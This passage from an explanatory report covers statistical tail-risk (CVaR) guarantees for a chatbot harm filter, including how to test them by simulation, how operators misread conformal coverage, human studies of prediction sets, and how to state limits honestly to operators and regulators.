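2. Draw a calibration set of the planned size and run the whole procedure on it, including any choice of t, prompt and threshold.
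3. Count a violation if the true CVaR of the selected system is above α.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and compare the share of violations with δ.

With δ = 0.05, a valid method has at most 500 violations on average in 10,000 runs. The standard deviation is about 22, so a count above 565 is strong evidence of a fault. If the guarantee is marginal, the team should instead average the true CVaR over all runs and check that it is no higher than α, allowing for simulation error.

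Suppose a filter has a loss of 1 in very slightly more than 2% of cases and 0 otherwise. Its CVaR at β = 0.9 is then just above a target of 0.2, so every certificate is a mistake. For 1,000 calibration cases, the expected number of mistakes follows from the binomial distribution:

| Method | Most failures with which it certifies the filter | Expected mistakes in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial limit | 12 | 380 |
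| L-statistics | 13 | 640 |
| L-statistics with the February 2025 formula for σ | 19 | 4,700 |

The test easily detects the formula that omits the losses, but it would usually also flag the correct L-statistic method, whose guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

The team should repeat the test with rare catastrophes, tied losses and small calibration sets. Manokhin tests his own package at small sizes, where a threshold that is off by one rank is easier to detect. At a 90% target, this error lowers coverage from 90% to 85% with 19 calibration cases, but only to 89.9% with 999. The simulation should also call the software the way the live system does. PUNCC's fault is most severe when the program handles one case at a time, so a test on large batches could miss it.

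## How should the guarantee be explained to operators?

People need different information about a tail-risk guarantee depending on their role. A moderator or doctor who acts on single outputs needs to know what to do with each one and that the guarantee doesn't apply to any output individually. An engineer who monitors the system needs to know when the guarantee stops holding and what to do then. A manager or regulator who approves the system needs to know the limits on harm, the evidence for them and which harms the evidence can't rule out. "The risk is below 0.2 with 95% confidence" isn't enough for any of them, and even specialists misread simpler guarantees.

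### Averages mistaken for promises about one case

A 95% confidence level refers to the share of all patients whose prediction sets contain the right disease. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), however, explains a set of two diseases, B and D, by saying that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". Suppose that 80% of patients have clear symptoms, and their sets contain the right disease 99% of the time. If the sets for the other patients contain it only 79% of the time, overall coverage is still 95%. A doctor given this explanation for an unclear case would expect one miss in 20, when the true rate is about one in five.

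In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman and colleagues (2025) note that decision makers naturally want a figure for the case in front of them. They cite medical papers that describe split conformal prediction as "personalized" or "individualized". In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Hullman criticises a *Nature Medicine* commentary for the same claim. She thinks people see that the method uses a patient's own data to build the set and wrongly conclude that the coverage rate is specific to that patient.

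A commenter on the post gave the example of ordering a biopsy whenever a model puts the probability of disease above 1%. This rule may catch nearly every case in a population, but an individual patient may still have good reason to decline an invasive test.

Operators can misread a CVaR bound in a similar way. Someone who reads that the worst tenth of answers have an average severity of at most 0.17 may think that no answer can be worse than 0.17. In the running example, however, 20 of the 1,000 reviewed answers had a loss of 0.5.

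Even a correct reading doesn't settle what to do. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, calculate the worst expected loss of an action from a prediction set as

worst loss inside the set + error rate × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)₊

Suppose a patient has chest pain, and a prediction set with a 5% error rate lists only two mild conditions. Sending the patient home has a loss of at most 1 if the set contains the true diagnosis, but a loss of 100 if the patient is having a heart attack. The worst expected loss of sending the patient home is therefore 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95. If keeping the patient for tests has a loss of 3 whatever the diagnosis, testing is better. The rule of Kiyani and colleagues uses only the diagnoses in the set, so it would send the patient home.

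Wang and Dobriban's formula assumes that the prediction sets have the stated coverage in every individual case, which no distribution-free method can usefully guarantee. With ordinary sets, the formula can guide decisions but guarantees nothing for each patient. It still shows that a doctor's instructions need to cover the consequences of a miss as well as how often misses happen.

### Confidence mistaken for the probability of safety

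The 95% in a high-probability bound means that the procedure gives valid limits for at least 95% of calibration sets. It is not the share of answers that are safe or the probability that one particular filter is safe.

The computer scientist Benjamin Recht has criticised conformal prediction partly because its usual guarantee is an average. In *On conformal prediction*, Cherian restates the argument with the example of a university admissions officer who wants to predict a range for an applicant's final grades. The guarantee averages over all possible applicants and all the past records that might have been used to set the range, but the officer has only one applicant and one set of records.

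Cherian accepts much of the second objection. With 100 past cases and a 90% target, his formulas give average coverage of 89.1% without the conformal correction and 90.1% with it. Coverage varies between calibration sets by much more than this one-point difference, so he describes the correction as removing a bias. He considers it most valuable for extreme quantiles and small samples.

The correction often matters for tail risk. With 100 cases and a 99% target, it lowers the average error rate from 2% to 1%.

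Cotton quotes Recht as also writing that conformal validity "almost invites you to use garbage prediction functions". The guarantee holds even for a useless model, so it isn't evidence that the model is good. Cotton recommends reporting coverage and forecast quality separately, and thinks conformal prediction is often ideal when coverage is the goal, as in making a shortlist. For a chatbot filter, the equivalent is to report the share of answers withheld along with the limit on harm.

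*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* shows why both figures matter. The study compared conformal sets for cervical images with the labels several experts gave each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones.

Cotton observes that claims about conformal prediction become stronger as they move from journals to practitioners. The documentation for StatsForecast, a forecasting library, gives conformal prediction a check mark for its "Calibration Guarantee" and other methods only a tilde. In Manokhin's audit, the library's default intervals fell far short of their coverage target.

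### "Distribution-free" mistaken for "assumption-free"

Hullman's post describes two misunderstandings about distribution shift. The conformal score measures how poorly a possible label fits the model's prediction, but some medical papers present it as a measure of how unusual a patient is, as if the method could detect a change in the patient population. Even the most general method she knows of requires the user to choose which class of shifts to protect against, but other papers suggest that newer methods can handle shifts without extra assumptions.

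*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) shows that coverage can fall far below its target on data from a new source. The study tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage ranged from 80% to 98% on test patients from the original dataset, but fell to between 21% and 25% on hospital records from another source. Guessing at random between the two possible answers would have been right about 50% of the time.

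The study correctly attributes this collapse to the difference between the two populations. It also attributes one model's 80% coverage on the original data to poorly calibrated probabilities, which is less convincing because the conformal guarantee doesn't depend on good probabilities. A small sample or an error in the procedure is a more likely explanation.

Hullman also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing all conformal methods because the simplest version guarantees only average coverage. Other versions guarantee coverage for groups named in advance or allow for certain distribution shifts. A useful warning can be as short as the one in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), which states in a few sentences that coverage may fail for subgroups, after a shift or in a single deployment.

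### Early experiments with prediction sets

The first studies with human participants asked whether a set of labels helps people more than a single label. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, found that it did in experiments with 120 people, although some conformal sets were too large to help. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, object that the earlier team hand-picked the test images, which favoured the sets and invalidated their coverage guarantee.

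In a preregistered trial by Cresswell and colleagues, 450 people identified objects in photographs, emotions in Reddit comments or types of names in sentences. They worked without help, with the model's three most likely labels, or with conformal sets that had about the same coverage as the three labels. On all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels, but they weren't consistently faster.

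On the Reddit comments, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people with its help did worse than the model alone. They also did worse than the model on the names, but not on the photographs.

Participants in the trial knew the coverage rate, and they chose a label from the conformal set about that often. Stated coverage on the three tasks was 94%, 92% and 98%, and participants chose from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time. People may therefore take a stated percentage at face value, and an exaggerated one could make them trust a system too much. This evidence is weak because the trial didn't vary the stated percentage while keeping the sets the same.

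*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports a more mixed result from 600 people. Each participant labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Twelve were heavily distorted by effects such as blur, snow or frost. The table gives the participants' accuracy with each kind of help; the last three rows are model estimates for the distorted images.

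| Images | No help | Top label | Top ten labels | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Easy, distorted | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, distorted, about 30 labels per set | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, distorted, about 91 labels per set | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Conformal sets helped most on hard images with sets of about 30 labels. When sets had about 91 labels, people did no better than without help. Many errors occurred even though the right label was on the screen, including 60% of the wrong answers people gave with conformal sets on undistorted images. The sets for distorted images happened to have coverage of at least 90%, so the experiment doesn't show how people cope when a shift breaks the guarantee.

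Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people should be free to choose a label outside the set. They collected about 194,000 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted images into 16 categories. People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could choose outside it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people with this freedom rarely chose the right label when the set omitted it, and more often gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one.

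This is a reason to restrict operators to the prediction set only while coverage holds. In the kidney study, a doctor who had to choose from the set would have been wrong for at least 75% of the patients from the second source. A company that restricts its operators needs a rule for lifting the restriction when monitoring detects a change.

### Newer experiments

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025) recruited 600 people for three tasks to study who benefits from the sets. In one task, participants guessed people's occupations from photographs. Compared with no help, ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for photographs of younger people and by 8% for those of older people. When the researchers calibrated separately for each age group to equalise coverage, the odds rose by 37% for photographs of younger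 people but fell by 9% for those of older people.

The model was less accurate on older people, so equal coverage required larger sets for them, and larger sets were less helpful. Equalising coverage widened the gap between groups on all three tasks, although many of the estimates for individual groups were uncertain, including both estimates for older people. Separate calibration protects a group's coverage, but if a person makes the final decision, the company also has to check how accurate those decisions are for each group.

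The participants in most of these studies were members of the public. *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested 62 cardiologists, who received either one suggested diagnosis or a set of them. Sets improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation in complex cases and by about two-thirds of one for cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. The researchers simulated the AI system, so the result is evidence for showing several diagnoses but doesn't establish that a conformal method is reliable.

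*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system that limits a person's choice of actions in a series of decisions, and reports a test with 1,600 people playing a wildfire game. UCSF's planned trial, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, will show about 100 clinicians AI predictions, including some that are deliberately misleading. It will test whether 95% confidence intervals, which need not be conformal, help clinicians recover from the misleading predictions.

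These experiments all concern help with individual decisions, so they offer little guidance on how to word a CVaR bound, which describes a whole system. General research on risk communication supports using counts such as "4 in 1,000" rather than words such as "rare", which readers interpret differently. The statement below follows that advice, but a company should still test it on its own operators.

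### A model statement for the chatbot filter

Suppose the company drew its 1,000 cases in September 2026, and the filter withheld 100 of them. Its statement could read:

> In September 2026, we drew 1,000 draft answers at random, and trained reviewers graded the harm each would cause. At its current setting, the filter withheld 100 answers, which we count as harmless. It let through 20 answers that would cause serious harm (0.5 on our scale) and none that would cause catastrophic harm (1). We conclude that, in the long run, at most 31 in 1,000 draft answers get through and cause serious or catastrophic harm, and at most 4 in 1,000 get through and cause catastrophic harm. The worst tenth of all cases have an average severity of at most 0.18. Our method produces a limit that is too low for at most one sample in 20, and we cannot tell whether this is one of those samples. The limits apply to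 all answers together, so they do not show that any single answer is safe, and a small group of users could receive harmful answers every time. This statement is no longer valid if we change the model, system prompt or filter, if we open the service to new kinds of users, or if the monitor raises an alarm. If any of these happens, operators must switch to the approved fallback setting, call the safety lead, and stay on the fallback until we issue a new statement.

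The severity limit is 0.18 because the two binomial limits give 0.172 and a published upper limit should always be rounded up. The 0.17 in earlier sections was rounded down.

The severity figure is the least informative part of the statement for most operators. A system with 17 catastrophes in 1,000 cases and no other harm would have the same CVaR, 0.17, as one with 34 cases of serious harm and no catastrophes. The separate limit of 4 in 1,000 rules out the first system. The company could leave the severity figure out of the moderators' version and keep it for the managers who set the CVaR target of 0.2.

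The approver should also see the limit on catastrophes as a daily count. In a service with a million cases a day, the data can't rule out as many as about 3,700 catastrophes a day. The engineer should also know that the limit applies to the long-run rate. At the highest rate allowed, about 31% of batches of 1,000 cases would contain five or more catastrophes, so one such batch wouldn't disprove the limit.

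The phrase "new kinds of users" is too vague to act on. The company should name events that staff can recognise, such as a launch in a new country or language. It also has to choose and test the fallback setting in advance, bearing in mind that withholding every answer can itself cause harm.

A marketing department might shorten the statement to this:

> Our filter is 95% safe. A distribution-free mathematical guarantee keeps worst-case harm below 0.17 for every user, and we found no catastrophic answers in 1,000 tests.

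| Misleading phrase | What the company can support |
|---|---|
| "95% safe" | The method gives valid limits for at least 95% of samples |
| "distribution-free mathematical guarantee" | The limits hold for any pattern of losses, but only while new cases come from the same source |
| "worst-case harm below 0.17" | The worst tenth of cases average at most 0.172, and a single answer can reach 1 |
| "for every user" | The limits cover all users together |
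| "no catastrophic answers in 1,000 tests" | True, but up to 4 in 1,000 remain possible |

To test the longer version, the company could give it to a few dozen operators and ask them questions with definite answers, such as whether an answer that passed the filter can still be catastrophic, or what to do if the provider updates the model tonight. If many operators get a question wrong, the company should rewrite that part of the statement.

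### What approvers need to see

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document some of the same information. Article 9 requires them to test the systems against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds, and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 13 requires instructions that give the expected accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, the performance for specific groups. Article 15 requires the instructions to state the accuracy levels and the metrics used.

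These articles don't mention CVaR or set a confidence level. A tail bound can be one of the metrics, but it doesn't satisfy any of the articles on its own. The articles don't apply to every chatbot, because the duties depend on what a system is for.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Approvers should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to their system.

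For medical software, Kladny and colleagues point to guidance that stresses continuous monitoring and transparency. They also cite FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline that recommends calibrated measures of uncertainty. They want reporting standards that make clear to doctors and regulators what a deployed conformal predictor can and can't do. Reports should at least give the size of the calibration set, the kind of guarantee and the plan for recalibration.

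An approver may also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The tail bound supports one claim in that argument:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tail risk is below the target on the chosen scale | The bound, with its sample size and confidence level |
| The scale covers the harms that matter | Incident records and a review by people who know the setting |
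| The sample represents current use | The sampling records and a comparison with recent traffic |
| The software calculates the bound correctly | A simulation test with known answers |
| Staff will respond in time if conditions change | Monitoring records and practice runs of the fallback |

A tighter bound doesn't repair the argument if one of the other claims fails. The approver may also decide that the remaining risk is too high even though the system meets its CVaR target. For the chatbot, showing that catastrophes occur in at most one in a million cases would take about three million reviewed cases with none. A company that can't review that many has to reduce the possible harm another way, such as by preventing the chatbot from answering questions about drug doses.
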